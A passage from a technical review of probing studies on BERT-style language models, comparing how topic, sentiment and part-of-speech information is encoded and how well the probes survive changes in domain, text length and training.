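Topic and part of speech both reached more than 90 percent of their final score in the first 0.5 percent of training, so topic appeared early, but no earlier than part of speech, a typical token-level concept. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an LSTM learned part of speech before topic. Sentiment took longer, and its late rise coincided with improvements on grammatical relations that depend on more distant words.

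Topic and sentiment also resembled different kinds of tasks. The researchers treated each probe's weights as a small subspace of the activation space and measured the angles between these subspaces. Topic overlapped most with named entities and categories of word meaning, which are token-level properties. Late in training, sentiment overlapped more with question answering and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together with the difference in layers, this suggests that BERT's information about topic comes largely from vocabulary, while sentiment depends more on how words combine. The two concepts therefore don't seem to be encoded in the same way, even though both are labels for whole documents.

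The subspaces kept moving even after the scores levelled off. Between consecutive checkpoints, they turned by about 45 degrees during the period of fastest learning and by 5 to 20 degrees near the end. A probe trained on one checkpoint might therefore do worse on a later one, even though a new probe would score just as well. In models that started from different random weights, the subspaces for the same task were more than 80 degrees apart, which is unsurprising because nothing in training forces two models to use the same coordinates. The depth at which the probes found each property was much more consistent.

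The study used description length to assess how easy each property was to learn. The code for part of speech kept getting shorter after its F1 had stopped rising, so the information was becoming easier to extract. But the study measured each task relative to a random model on the same task, so the results show how much training helped with each property, not whether topic is easier to learn than part of speech.

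### New domains, wordings and lengths

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tested some of their probes on new kinds of text. They trained the sentiment probe on film reviews and tested it on tweets, and they trained the part-of-speech probe on news and magazines and tested it on conversations and web pages. Scores were generally lower on the new texts for both kinds of concept. Continued training of BERT helped the sentiment probe more on tweets than on film reviews, so scores on familiar text can understate later improvements in how well a concept transfers. These results can't settle which kind of concept is more stable, because the researchers didn't run this test for topic and a drop in score also depends on how different the two sets of texts are.

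Recent work gives more reason to be cautious about document-level probes. In one setting, the probes for malicious requests in *False Sense of Security* lost most of their accuracy once misleading cues were removed from the texts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* reports that probes for language level didn't carry over from one collection of essays to another. By contrast, Lee and Kondor's sentiment probe lost little performance when they excluded texts containing the words most useful to a word-count classifier. Token-level concepts can fail too, as the "living room" latent did on French sentences. None of these studies tested both kinds of concept under the same change.

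A probe can score lower on shorter texts even if the encoding stays the same. In the averaging example with r = 0.05, a probe with an AUC of 0.81 on 100-token texts would get 0.71 on 10-token texts. Small disturbances can also have less effect on longer texts, which may be why one extra word caused errors in Donnelly and Roegiest's sentiment probe on SST but not on IMDB.

Differences in length can also mislead a probe. Bhalla and colleagues used their SAE to study a dataset in which people chose the less harmful of two chatbot replies. Latents for crime and violence were more active in the rejected replies, as expected, but so were latents for transition words and formal language, which have no obvious connection with harm. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. Often the chosen reply was a short, irrelevant sentence, while the rejected one answered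 a harmful request at length. The difference in length also correlated more strongly with the activity of the unexpected latents than with the activity of the latents for harmful subjects. A probe trained to predict which reply people rejected could therefore learn these signs of length and fail on replies of equal length.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether document-level concepts are more robust, a researcher would need to give both kinds of concept the same advantages.

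| What to match | How to match it |
|---|---|
| Texts | Label the same documents for topic, sentiment and part of speech |
| Class balance | Use yes-or-no tasks with equal numbers of positives and negatives |
| Training data | Run the comparison with equal numbers of documents, then with equal numbers of labels |
| Pooling | Use one token for every concept, then average the same number of tokens for every concept |
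| Vocabulary | Compare document probes with a bag-of-words classifier, and part-of-speech probes with a rule that gives each word its most common tag |
| Effect of training the model | Repeat everything on a copy with random weights |

Averaging can work for token-level concepts too. For example, a probe could distinguish the average activation of 20 adjectives from that of 20 nouns. All 20 words should come from the same document, so that their noise is correlated as it is for a topic probe. If part of speech then gains as much from averaging as topic does, averaging explains the difference between them.

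The concepts being compared should also start from the same probe score. An AUC of 0.99 can fall by 0.05 and still be excellent, while the same fall from 0.60 removes half of the advantage over chance. A researcher could choose topic and part-of-speech tasks with similar scores and similar advantages over the vocabulary baselines, then reduce the training data, add noise of the same size, ablate directions that account for equal shares of the variance, and change the domain and length of the texts. If the topic probes' scores consistently fell less under the same pooling, that would be good evidence that topic is encoded more robustly.

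None of the studies in this section fully compares document-level concepts with token-level ones. Tamkin et al. and Müller-Eberstein et al. probed single tokens for both kinds of concept, and Müller-Eberstein et al. also used models with random weights. But in both studies, the topic and part-of-speech labels came from different texts and had different numbers of classes. Bhalla et al. used the same exam questions for subject and part of speech, but they aimed to compare sparse autoencoders and didn't match the difficulty of the two tasks.
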